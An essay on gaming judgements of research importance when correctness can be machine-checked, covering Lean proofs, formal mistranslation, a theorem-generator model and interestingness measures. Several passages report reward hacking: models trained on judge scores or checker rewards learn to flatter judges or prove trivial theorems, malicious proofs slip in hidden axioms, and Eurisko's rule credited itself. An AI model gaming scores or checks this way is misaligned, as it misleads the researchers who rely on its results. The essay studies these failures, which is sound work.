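# Gaming judgements of importance when correctness can be checked

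## What can be checked in a research result, and what is left to judgement?

Fixed rules can settle some questions about a research result in mathematics or computing. Software can confirm that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, and anyone with the code and the data can rerun a program and compare its score with the published one. A result is correct in this sense if it is true, or does what its authors claim, by a standard that a machine or an agreed procedure can apply. Importance is how much a correct result is worth having. People still judge this, usually with the help of proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as citations, the fame of a problem or a reviewer's score. Gaming the judgement means raising the proxy without raising the importance, which is possible even when every step of the work is correct.

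Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, give a small example. With a short script they generated an equation and had a machine verify it. It has the form A + B × C × D = E, and the four parts on the left are

$$A = \frac{\Gamma(1/2)^2}{\pi}, \qquad B = e^{i\pi} + 2, \qquad C = \varphi^2 - \varphi, \qquad D = -2\,\zeta(0).$$

The right-hand side, E, is the exponential function applied to the endless sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on.

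Each famous constant or function on the left is used to write the number 1. The Gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, equals √π at 1/2, so the first term is π/π. Euler's identity makes $e^{i\pi}$ equal to −1, and adding 2 gives 1. The golden ratio φ, about 1.618, satisfies φ² = φ + 1, so φ² − φ is 1. The Riemann zeta function equals −1/2 at zero, and multiplying by −2 gives 1. The sum on the right converges to the natural logarithm of 2, whose exponential is 2. The equation therefore reduces to 1 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 2.

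The equation is correct but trivial, meaning that nobody in the field would value it. Making another takes almost no effort, since any expression equal to 1 can be added as a factor. Li and colleagues also prove theorems about how little a checker helps in finding valuable statements, but the example doesn't depend on them.

### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is software in which a mathematician or an AI system writes definitions, statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Most of the recent cases use Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted, so acceptance shows that the formal statement follows from those axioms. Lean treats an unfinished step as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names the three standard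 axioms and explains how to list the axioms behind any given theorem, which reveals any unfinished steps.

Lean can check a proof of a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the original question. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a translator who writes "natural numbers" without excluding 0 has written a false statement, because $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$. A system could then give a valid disproof of the mistranslated statement without disproving Fermat's Last Theorem.

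Other slips are harder to see. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library assigns arbitrary "junk values" where ordinary mathematics assigns none (a number divided by zero is 0, for instance). *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) warns that such values can weaken a statement without the proof checker detecting it. It says a machine-checked proof "certifies its formal statement and nothing else". It also advises against simply handing the comparison between the formal statement and the intended one to AI reviewers, which disagreed with one another.

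Mathematical statements are often mistranslated into formal language, even where experts look for such errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its maintainers have so far fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. At least 83 per cent of those errors came from mistranslating an accurate and explicit source.

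A formal proof also does not show that the prose proof published beside it is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to put into Lean a faulty argument that the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The chatbot instead supplied a proof based on the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. They found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function and the closest Lean estimate uses five. They do not allege that the paper's argument is wrong. They argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but the written argument still needs ordinary review, which matters because other mathematicians learn from the written argument.

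The kernel does not check a result against the literature or the aims of a field, so it cannot show whether the result is new or valuable. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats originality, significance and external review as separate evidence that formal checking cannot replace.

### What a reproducible score certifies

Suppose a paper reports that a new program answers 62 of 100 test questions correctly, while an earlier method, the baseline, answers 55. A second laboratory runs the same program on the same questions and also gets 62. The rerun confirms the program's score on this test with these settings. It does not show whether the questions measure the ability named in the paper's title, or whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new program. It also does not show whether 62 was the only run or the best of twenty, or whether seven more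 correct answers make a difference to the field.

These gaps occur in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which many evaluations of AI agents left out runs that had failed, crashed or never started, and in which a different reporting rule could materially change the score. They also cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants that mechanically confirmed 398 faults, some of them vacuous theorems, whose assumptions can never all hold, so that any conclusion follows from them. A prover earns full marks on such an item, and the mark reproduces perfectly. (The same audit raised 4,833 flags in all, but most of these were only warnings for someone to look into.)

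### Novelty, significance and relevance

Importance has three parts, and a result can have one without the others. One part is novelty, which depends on whether the result, or the idea behind it, was already known. GPT-f, an early language-model prover, found 23 shorter proofs that the maintainers of the Metamath library accepted. The proofs were new and valid, but the library already contained the theorems they proved. Jiang and colleagues note that this was a real contribution to the library, but that calling it the discovery of new theorems would be wrong.

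Significance is how much a result changes what a field understands or can do. The equation $2592 = 2^5 \cdot 9^2$, in which the digits on the left reappear in order on the right, is true and may well have been new when the puzzle-maker Henry Dudeney published it in 1917, but it leads to no further mathematics. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) write that a true theorem can fail to interest mathematicians either because nobody learns anything from it or because it concerns structures with no bearing on the rest of mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) similarly says that the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the institute offers a million dollars, differ from "fiendish crosswords" because they force mathematicians to develop new structures and methods.

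One objection is that interest is subjective, so there is nothing definite to game. Weatherall and Wolfson answer that interest is judged against the goals working mathematicians actually pursue, which do not include producing strings of permitted sentences. That seems enough to rule out the dressed-up 1 + 1 = 2. It helps less where mathematicians disagree about their goals, and they can disagree sharply even over a celebrated theorem. The mathematician Tao (2026) recorded in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that exists only as an enormous Lean file. Weatherall and Wolfson hold that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing.

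It seems that a result can advance a field before people fully understand it. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Those theorems now hold without the assumption, so number theorists can do more than before, even though their understanding has yet to catch up. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) states that the principles behind its prizes concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

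A result is relevant if it answers the question people cared about, and not only the question as written. The Navier–Stokes prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that it can, along with a Lean version. The official problem statement offers four alternatives, and the proof establishes the two that permit an external force acting on the fluid. The translation into Lean was faithful. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI proved the statement already in that collection, with only technical adaptations.

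But most specialists had been thinking of a fluid with no such force. In September, a correct proof of a faithfully translated statement had therefore missed the question that most of them were asking. Two weeks later Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that three other mathematicians had proved that the blow-up disappears once the force is removed, so the method could not extend to the unforced case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that the prize problem was settled but the main problem was not. However, Diego Córdoba, who helped to develop the forced approach, pointed out that every known fluid is under some external force, though the force in this proof was highly contrived. By 20 November, Tao reported, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI heavily to solve the main problem, proving blow-up without a force by a different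 route, again with a Lean formalization.

### How a judgement of importance goes wrong

A proxy for importance works only as long as it rises and falls with importance. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated in a later, broader form, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This happens because the link between proxy and importance depends on how people ordinarily produce results, and pressure to raise the proxy changes how they produce them.

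Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, use "smell" for the impression that experienced mathematicians form of an argument well before they check its steps. This impression was useful evidence of a proof's quality because people who lacked good intuition also tended to leave superficial faults. AI systems can produce text that has none of those faults but contains a basic error, so the look of a proof is now much weaker evidence of its quality. Signs that a result is important could become less reliable in the same way.

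Gaming can arise through intention, training or selection. The familiar case is intentional, where an author knows that a theorem is minor and writes the introduction to hide it. Training can produce gaming even if the model doesn't know that its work is minor. If developers reward a model whenever a judge gives its work a high score, training strengthens whatever raised the score, including a confident tone or a famous name in the title. If they reward it for each theorem that a checker accepts and let it choose the theorems, it can earn the most reward for the least computation by proving easy ones.

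Selecting the highest-scoring result can exaggerate its importance even when every author is honest and no model has learned to game the judge. If a judge scores 100 equally important results, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, and that result gets the prize or the headline. If true importance also varies normally, with the same standard deviation, error will still account on average for half of the top score's lead over the mean score.

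When automated provers are run on the *Formal Conjectures* collection, inspecting the proofs and disproofs they return mostly reveals faulty statements, because a statement with a mistake in it is often far easier to settle than the real conjecture. If someone published the raw output as a list of solved problems, most of the entries would be the result of typing errors and forgotten conditions. A rule against dishonesty would not prevent this, since it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

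The main routes by which a correct result can gain more credit than it deserves are these:

- Authors or systems pick easy targets, such as a problem that has stayed open only because few people tried it (some of the hundreds of questions that Paul Erdős left behind may be of this sort).
- They read a question by its letter and answer a version that its authors would not have bothered to ask.
- They choose a flattering comparison, for example a weak baseline or the one test on which the new method does well.
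- They ignore prior work, through a poor search or a convenient one, and present a known result as new.
- They inflate the framing. Jiang and colleagues mention an October 2026 result on the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, that covers one special class of geometric objects; a headline can easily drop the restriction.
- They report successes and leave out the rest of the attempted set, meaning all the problems they tried, so that ten solutions out of ten look the same as ten out of a thousand.
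- They work on the proxy itself, by trading citations or by writing for the known tastes of a human reviewer or an LLM judge, a large language model that scores research.

All of these leave correctness intact, whereas faking correctness means making a checker accept a claim that has no valid proof, or making a test report a score the program did not achieve. The Lean Language Reference separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and as a precaution it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A malicious file might add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or run code that gets a theorem accepted without the kernel checking it. Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which a weak filter, which compiled the proof and scanned its text, missed hidden axioms that a stricter kernel-level check caught.

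Engineers can keep fixing such holes. Lean's strictest procedure builds the suspect proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. A person must still check that the trusted copy is right. The dressed-up 1 + 1 = 2 would pass all these checks because its proof is valid.

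## Could a perfect proof checker tell valuable theorems from trivial ones?

Besides their dressed-up version of 1 + 1 = 2, Li and colleagues built a mathematical model of a system that produces theorems with the help of a perfect proof checker, and proved what such a system can and cannot guarantee about the theorems' value. In the model, the checker can keep the system from asserting anything false, but it doesn't help the system choose between candidate notions of value that share the same axioms.

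### The model

The model has three infinite sets of statements, each inside the one before:

- F contains every statement that the checker accepts.
- H contains the valuable statements in F.
- C contains the statements in H that the literature records, now or at any later time.

The system, called the generator, is given a possibly infinite list of candidate sets that includes H, but it isn't told which one is H. In each round, an adversary reveals one more statement from C, in whatever order makes the generator's task hardest. The generator can then use the checker to test whether statements belong to F, finitely many times, before it outputs a statement that the adversary has not yet revealed.

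An output is false if it lies outside F, trivial if it lies in F but outside H, and valuable if it lies in H. ("False" is a loose word here, because F also leaves out statements such as the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.)

Now put the statements of H in a fixed order. The density α is the share of them that the literature records, and coverage is the share that the generator outputs at some point in an endless run. Formally, coverage is

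$$\liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap H_N|}{N},$$

where O is the set of everything the generator ever outputs and $H_N$ is the first N statements of H. Replacing O with C gives α. The lower limit (lim inf) is there because the share might never settle down to one value.

### What the checker adds

The most ambitious goal is to learn value exactly. From some round on, the generator would propose all the valuable statements not yet revealed, and nothing else. (For this goal it proposes a whole set in each round, and the adversary eventually reveals all of H.)

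Whether this is possible without a checker depends on the list of candidates. Dana Angluin's 1980 condition is that every candidate must contain a finite set of telltale examples that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. Suppose mathematics has endlessly many topics, and the candidates for H are the theorems of the first topic, those of the first two topics, and so on, plus the theorems of all topics together. Any finite set of examples comes from finitely many topics, so some narrower candidate also contains them all. The widest candidate therefore has no telltale set, and no generator can learn value exactly from this list.

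Li and colleagues prove that a perfect checker leaves this condition unchanged when all the candidates share the same F. The checker's answers depend only on F, so they are the same whichever candidate is right. If a generator could succeed with the checker, an engineer could build those answers into it beforehand, and it would succeed without the checker. When F isn't built into the generator, the checker can provide information about F, but this helps only if F carries information about H. The checker therefore doesn't help mathematicians who have already agreed on their axioms to tell valuable theorems from trivial ones.

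This argument covers more than yes-or-no answers. The generator has unlimited computing power in the model, so it could have access to every fact about F, including the length of each theorem's shortest proof. Such facts would help only if someone had already narrowed the list of candidates by deciding, for example, that valuable theorems have short statements and long proofs. Any formula for interest involves such a decision.

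Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that a generator shown both valuable and worthless examples can learn value exactly from any countable list of candidates. But a proof checker never marks trivial theorems as worthless, because it rejects only statements that are not theorems.

The checker does help with the weaker goal of covering every valuable statement and asserting nothing false, with trivial statements allowed. The generator can propose everything the checker accepts. Without a checker, this goal can be impossible. In the topics example, suppose F varies too, so that if only the first ten topics are valuable, all statements in later topics are false. A generator that proposes statements from every topic then asserts falsehoods if the narrow candidate is right, and one that stops at the tenth topic misses infinitely many valuable statements if the widest candidate is right. The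 adversary can keep revealing examples that fit both candidates, and Li and colleagues prove that it can defeat every generator this way.

When F is already known, the checker therefore changes the unavoidable errors from false statements to trivial ones, without reducing their number. This is a modest benefit, since proposing everything the checker accepts amounts to listing all of mathematics. In one example, Li and colleagues count a statement as valuable if it becomes very short once suitable abbreviations are available. They show that the valuable share of all statements up to a given length falls towards zero as that length grows.

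### The price of covering unrecorded theorems

A generator that outputs one statement at a time can avoid trivial statements almost entirely, but it then covers little. Kleinberg and Wei (*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, 2025) proved that a generator can guarantee coverage of α/2 while outputting only valuable statements from some round on, and that no such generator can guarantee more. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives the same guarantee with a simpler algorithm. Li and colleagues proved that for certain pairs of candidates, the best possible guarantee rises to 1 − α/2 if the generator may output infinitely many trivial statements, however rarely.

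Their construction is easy to follow when α is 0.4. Let every whole number, including 0, stand for a provable statement. There are two candidates for the valuable ones:

- Under the narrow candidate, only numbers ending in 4 or 8 are valuable.
- Under the wide candidate, all even numbers are valuable.

The adversary reveals only numbers ending in 4 or 8. The literature then contains every valuable statement if the narrow candidate is right, but only two of every five (α = 0.4) if the wide one is. The generator receives the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way.

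In most rounds the adversary reveals the lowest number ending in 4 or 8 that neither side has used. The generator can do no better than take the next one, so the two sides share these numbers about equally. (In rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the adversary instead reveals a number that the generator has already output, if there is one. This ensures that it eventually reveals every number ending in 4 or 8, and it happens too rarely to change the shares.)

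A generator that outputs only finitely many trivial statements whichever candidate is right can output only finitely many numbers ending in 0, 2 or 6, because all of them are trivial under the narrow candidate. It behaves the same way under the wide candidate, so there it covers only 0.2, half of the recorded 0.4. Allowing it a million guesses does not help, because it eventually uses them up and infinitely many unrecorded statements remain.

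Now suppose that in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on the generator outputs the lowest unused even number, whatever its last digit, and otherwise competes for the 4s and 8s as before. There are infinitely many square-numbered rounds, so it eventually outputs every number ending in 0, 2 or 6. Under the wide candidate, it covers all of the unrecorded 0.6 and half of the recorded 0.4, for a total of 0.8. No generator can do better against this adversary, because the adversary always gets the other half of the recorded numbers.

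| Generator | If only the 4s and 8s are valuable | If all even numbers are valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Never guesses beyond the record | coverage 0.5, no trivial outputs | coverage 0.2, no trivial outputs |
| Guesses in square-numbered rounds | coverage 0.5, about 100 trivial outputs in the first 10,000 | coverage 0.8, no trivial outputs |

There are 100 square numbers up to 10,000, so about 1 per cent of the first 10,000 outputs are trivial under the narrow candidate. The share falls to 0.1 per cent in the first million and keeps falling towards zero. The generator has to guess with no information about which candidate is right, and the same guesses are all trivial under the narrow candidate and all valuable under the other. The trivial outputs and the coverage of 0.8 therefore never occur under the same candidate.

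### From the model to real mathematics

The theorem does not predict how many trivial statements a real system must produce, because it describes an endless run, in which any schedule of guesses that never stops eventually gives the same coverage. A generator that guessed only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 14 guesses in its first 10,000 rounds and still eventually reach 0.8. But the first 1,000 even numbers include 600 that the literature leaves out, and the generator needs one guess for each. It makes those guesses by round 360,000 if it guesses in square-numbered rounds, but needs more than $10^{180}$ rounds if it uses the powers of two. Either way, all 600 guesses are trivial if the narrow candidate is right, so a vanishing rate of trivial statements can mean that the generator takes a very long time to make the same number of them.

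Simulations by Li and colleagues show the same delay. With α at one third, the predicted coverage is about 0.833. They measured 0.832 over the first 10,000 valuable statements, but only after 45 million rounds.

The 1 − α/2 figure also comes from a particular family of examples. For an arbitrary countable list of candidates, Li and colleagues guarantee coverage of only 1 − α when infinitely many trivial statements are allowed. That is 0.6 when α is 0.4, but if the literature records more than two thirds of what is valuable, it is less than the α/2 available without trivial statements. Some families need no trivial statements. In one of them, a single telltale example rules out every smaller candidate, so the generator can learn value exactly, provided that the adversary eventually reveals everything valuable. A different family does need them, and its coverage is 0 with finitely many trivial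 statements and 1 with infinitely many.

In the example with even numbers, every statement is provable, so the checker rules nothing out. The result is about how little a record of valuable statements shows about which other statements are valuable. Real systems have more to learn from, because mathematicians don't publish in the order that would make learning hardest. They also write surveys, reviews and referee reports in which they call some correct results routine, and these give a learner the labelled examples of worthless theorems that the model leaves out. The model also assumes that the set of valuable statements is fixed and that all of them are equally valuable. In practice, the tenth variation on a good theorem is worth less than the first, and a result can gain or lose value as its field changes.

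Li and colleagues say that a system that certifies 100,000 mostly shallow statements a day is not faulty for that reason alone. This seems right. Honest exploration can also produce many trivial theorems, so a large number of them is weak evidence of gaming, but that doesn't justify claiming credit for all of them. Li and colleagues recommend keeping an archive of everything the system finds and publishing a separate selection from it. Their own theorem shows that the checker cannot make this selection, so someone must still make it.

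### Correctness and the value of a proof

The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908) that selection is central to mathematical discovery. Anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, he wrote, but most of them would be of no interest: "Invention is discernment, choice." In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), he added that "choice" was not quite the right word, because it suggests a buyer looking through samples one by one. He thought that most useless combinations never enter a good mathematician's mind.

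Li and colleagues overstate the connection when they write that Poincaré's remark "turns out to be a theorem about all generators". Poincaré was describing how people find some valuable mathematics, whereas the theorem is about guaranteeing a share of all valuable mathematics. A mathematician who never thinks of a useless combination may still miss many useful ones.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a geometer and Fields Medallist, thought the question to start with was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with an enormous computer calculation, and their proof was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy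 arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

He compared this to printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realising that he hadn't wanted the printout. Collas (2026) begins an essay on mathematics and AI with a related passage, in which Thurston calls it a myth that mathematicians can measure progress by the number of theorems they deduce. Thurston also thought that giving too much credit for theorems held mathematics back, because it hid how much people learn from one another. Theorem counts were therefore a doubtful measure of progress long before AI systems could easily raise them.

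Weatherall and Wolfson turn these ideas into a philosophical argument that a correct proof can still lack epistemic value, which they define as doing what mathematicians need proofs to do. The theorem may be uninteresting, and even a correct proof of an interesting theorem may not help anyone see why the theorem is true. They add that the most important work is often finding the right definitions, and a proof assistant will accept pointless definitions as well as good ones.

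Even people who see formal proof as the standard of correctness can agree with much of this. Jeremy Avigad, whom Weatherall and Wolfson treat as a leading defender of that standard, writes that mathematics aims at understanding as well as true statements (Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*). But *As Thurston Says* contrasts Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe their work very differently. Some of them may care more than he did about knowing that a theorem is true.

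Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that correctness is not necessary, mainly by citing errors that led to good mathematics. In the papers that founded algebraic topology, beginning in 1895, Poincaré claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same pattern of holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and related ones earned four Fields Medals, one of which Grigori Perelman declined. Their other main example is Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it just before the last volume appeared, and the failure prompted decades of work on the foundations of mathematics.

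This half of the argument is weaker. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself and that mathematicians eventually need correct arguments. Their examples became valuable largely because people found the errors and worked out what was true instead. The examples do show that crediting only machine-checked proofs would give Poincaré nothing for his mistaken claim and full credit to anyone who proved a disguised version of 1 + 1 = 2.

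### Are trivial theorems useful as raw material?

The strongest reply is that any theorem that has been checked might be useful later. Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, as they have been able to with the generalized Riemann hypothesis since the Lean proof of November 2026. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves accept that just knowing that a statement is true can be valuable when it helps to prove others. They also point out that mathematicians' interests change, so a theorem that looks worthless today may not in fifty years. Storage is cheap, and a large archive of checked proofs could help to train better provers.

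Some theorems find a use long after they are proved. The RSA encryption method, from 1977, relies on a theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. But mathematicians valued Euler's theorem long before anyone used it for encryption. Cases like this show that important mathematics can find unexpected applications, not that an arbitrary provable statement is likely to find one. Weatherall and Wolfson similarly doubt that correct mathematics with no fruitful purpose behind it will ever find a use.

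The benefit of storing a theorem also depends on how hard it would be to prove again. If a prover can establish a statement in a second, storing it saves only a second. An archive of difficult theorems could save much more time, although someone with a problem would still have to recognise which theorem helps.

There is a reasonable case for keeping trivial theorems, particularly as training data, but a poor one for giving their authors credit before anyone knows whether the theorems matter. If one theorem in a million later turns out to matter, a system that gives credit for every certified theorem will have given the same credit for each of the other 999,999.

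## Can a formula measure how interesting a theorem is?

A program that explores mathematics without a set goal has to choose which concept or conjecture to work on next, so its programmer has to put some notion of interest into code. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) surveyed five such programs and found six considerations behind their scores. The first three are whether a conjecture fits the known examples, whether it is new to the program, and whether it is in some way surprising. The other three are how many objects a concept applies to, how simple it is, and whether it helps with a task the user has set.

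They also point out that the same measurement can support opposite judgements. Only one even number is prime, so one program might rate the concept "even prime" as dull because it has a single example, while another might rate it as interesting because "2 is the only even prime" is a conjecture worth stating.

### The early discovery programs

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and 242 rules of thumb for inventing and rating new ones. Each rule that proposed a task attached reasons with numerical values, and AM ranked the tasks by a formula that used the number of reasons and a weighted sum of the values. AM rated a concept as more interesting if it had derived the concept in more than one way, or if all the concept's examples satisfied some condition that few things satisfy, and as less interesting if repeated searches found few examples.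 Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, along with theorems such as unique factorisation (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way). AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Other researchers doubted how much of this AM had done by itself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and Lenat published a reply. Colton and colleagues point out that a user could interrupt AM to name a concept, which raised its interest, and that 33 of the 43 rules for rating concepts derived a concept's interest from that of something else. If Lenat named division, AM became much more likely to reach the number of divisors and then the primes. AM could invent only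 about 170 concepts, so a few hints could steer most of a session.

Lenat later offered another explanation for AM's high success rate. AM worked by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and Lenat argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. On either explanation, the formula for interest deserves less credit than AM's results suggest. AM also invented many useless concepts, such as an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a set.

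Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also write new rules of thumb, and it gave each rule a numerical worth. One rule that Eurisko wrote soon reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The conjectures were as good as before, and nobody had intended the rule to be credited with them.

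Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti had a narrower aim. It conjectures inequalities between invariants of graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. An invariant is a number such as the maximum degree, the largest number of edges at any node. Its eighteenth published conjecture is that

$$\text{chromatic number} + \text{radius} \;\le\; \text{maximum degree} + \text{number of nodes with that degree}.$$

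The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the nodes so that no two joined nodes match, and the radius measures the graph's size. One filter rejects inequalities whose two sides mean nearly the same thing, such as "x is at most x + 1". Another, the Dalmatian heuristic, accepts a new upper bound only if, for at least one graph in the database, it improves on all of Graffiti's earlier bounds.

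By 2000, more than 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures. But the program's filters mainly removed conjectures that were obvious or added nothing. Fajtlowicz himself supplied invariants that graph theorists already cared about, chose a type of statement that they find useful, threw out conjectures he could easily prove, and sent promising ones to colleagues.

Colton's own program, HR, came closest to a general formula. It rates a concept by a weighted sum of several measures. For example, a concept scores higher for novelty if few other concepts sort the known objects into the same groups. When HR conjectures that two definitions are equivalent, it measures surprise by the share of earlier concepts used in only one of the definitions. HR found 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopaedia, and a theorem that if the divisors of a number add up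 to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. (The divisors of 16 add up to 31, and there are five of them.) The user sets the weights to suit the kind of concept they want, so the formula still depends on the user's judgement.

### Compression, proof length and learned measures

Several newer measures reward a theorem for the work it saves. Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed in 2024 that valuable mathematics consists of short descriptions that lie close to many provable statements. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, turns this idea of compression into a formula for the space that a library saves by stating a theorem once:

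$$\text{gain} = \max(u-1,\,0)\times P - S.$$

Here u is the number of later proofs that use the theorem, P is the length of its proof and S is the length of its statement. Without the theorem, each of the u later proofs would have to include its P-symbol proof. If four later proofs use a theorem with a 500-symbol proof and a 20-symbol statement, the gain is 3 × 500 − 20 = 1,480 symbols.

A program can't calculate the gain when it first proves a theorem, because nobody has used the theorem yet. If the program also writes the later proofs, it can raise the gain by citing the theorem in them. Proving a hundred routine corollaries that each cite the theorem raises the gain to 49,480.

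In 2026, Patel and colleagues proposed a measure that is available immediately, the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. The idea is that a short statement with a long proof represents a lot of work. Gangloff reports that they checked the measure against how much a theorem compresses the library, and gives an obvious exception in each direction. Some routine calculations score high because they have short statements and long proofs, while Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes scores low because its proof takes only a few lines.

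Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, also suggest ranking theorems by how much they compress other proofs. They add that a discovery system's choices should be tested independently, including by people.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) searched for a formula instead of choosing one. A language model wrote and revised short programs that score mathematical concepts, and the search kept the programs that helped an exploring agent rediscover more of a set of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, an agent that acted at random found an average of 4.4 of these in a one-minute run. With the best measure adapted from HR, which favours concepts built in few steps, the agent averaged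 8.6, and with an equal mixture of all five HR measures it averaged 5.9. With the best learned programs it averaged about 24, although this varied a lot between searches.

This is a large improvement at finding items on a list that people had already selected. Even so, the best measures scored the concept of equality too highly, and the agent filled its theories with redundant or vacuous statements.

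Training can produce the same kind of failure. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a system that invents its own conjectures and learns to prove them, aiming for conjectures that are hard but still provable. When the system could not also learn from facts it had come across during failed proof attempts, the share of its arithmetic conjectures that it proved rose sharply, because most of them had become trivial. The system kept adding assumptions that the proof didn't need, and the most common conclusion was often 0 = 0.

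Some developers now ask a language model to judge how interesting a theorem is instead of using a formula. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) instructs a reviewing model to rate a conjecture's interest from 1 to 3, where 1 means few people would care.

### A test against what mathematicians single out

Gangloff argues that nobody had compared these measures with the theorems that mathematicians themselves pick out, and did so using Mathlib, Lean's main library. The study covers 237,115 theorems written by hand, with three labels for the ones that people have singled out:

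- "Marked" theorems are those that the notes at the top of a Mathlib file list among its main results. There are 3,205 of them.
- "Listed" theorems appear on at least one of four lists kept alongside the library, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems and the topics of an undergraduate course.
- "Named" theorems have a note that calls them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684 of them.

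Gangloff describes each theorem by 15 features that a computer can calculate once it has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and how far the statement is from any earlier one. Two others are depth, which is the length of the longest chain of results leading to the theorem, and breadth, which is how evenly the results it uses are spread across subfields. Gangloff converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, then uses logistic regression to find the weights that best predict each label. The final score is a weighted sum, as in HR, but the weights are learned from mathematicians' choices.

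The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen marked theorem above a randomly chosen unmarked one from the same subfield. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
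| Depth | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| LLM judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combined features clearly beat any single measure, but they would still make a poor filter. About 1.35 per cent of the theorems are marked, or 135 in a subfield of 10,000. With an AUROC of 0.783, a marked theorem in that subfield would rank below about 2,100 unmarked ones on average.

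Adding a theorem's later use to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, probably because proofs often rely on technical lemmas that nobody finds interesting in themselves. This is some evidence against compression measures that depend on use. It is also encouraging for a program that explores mathematics, because the program has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it.

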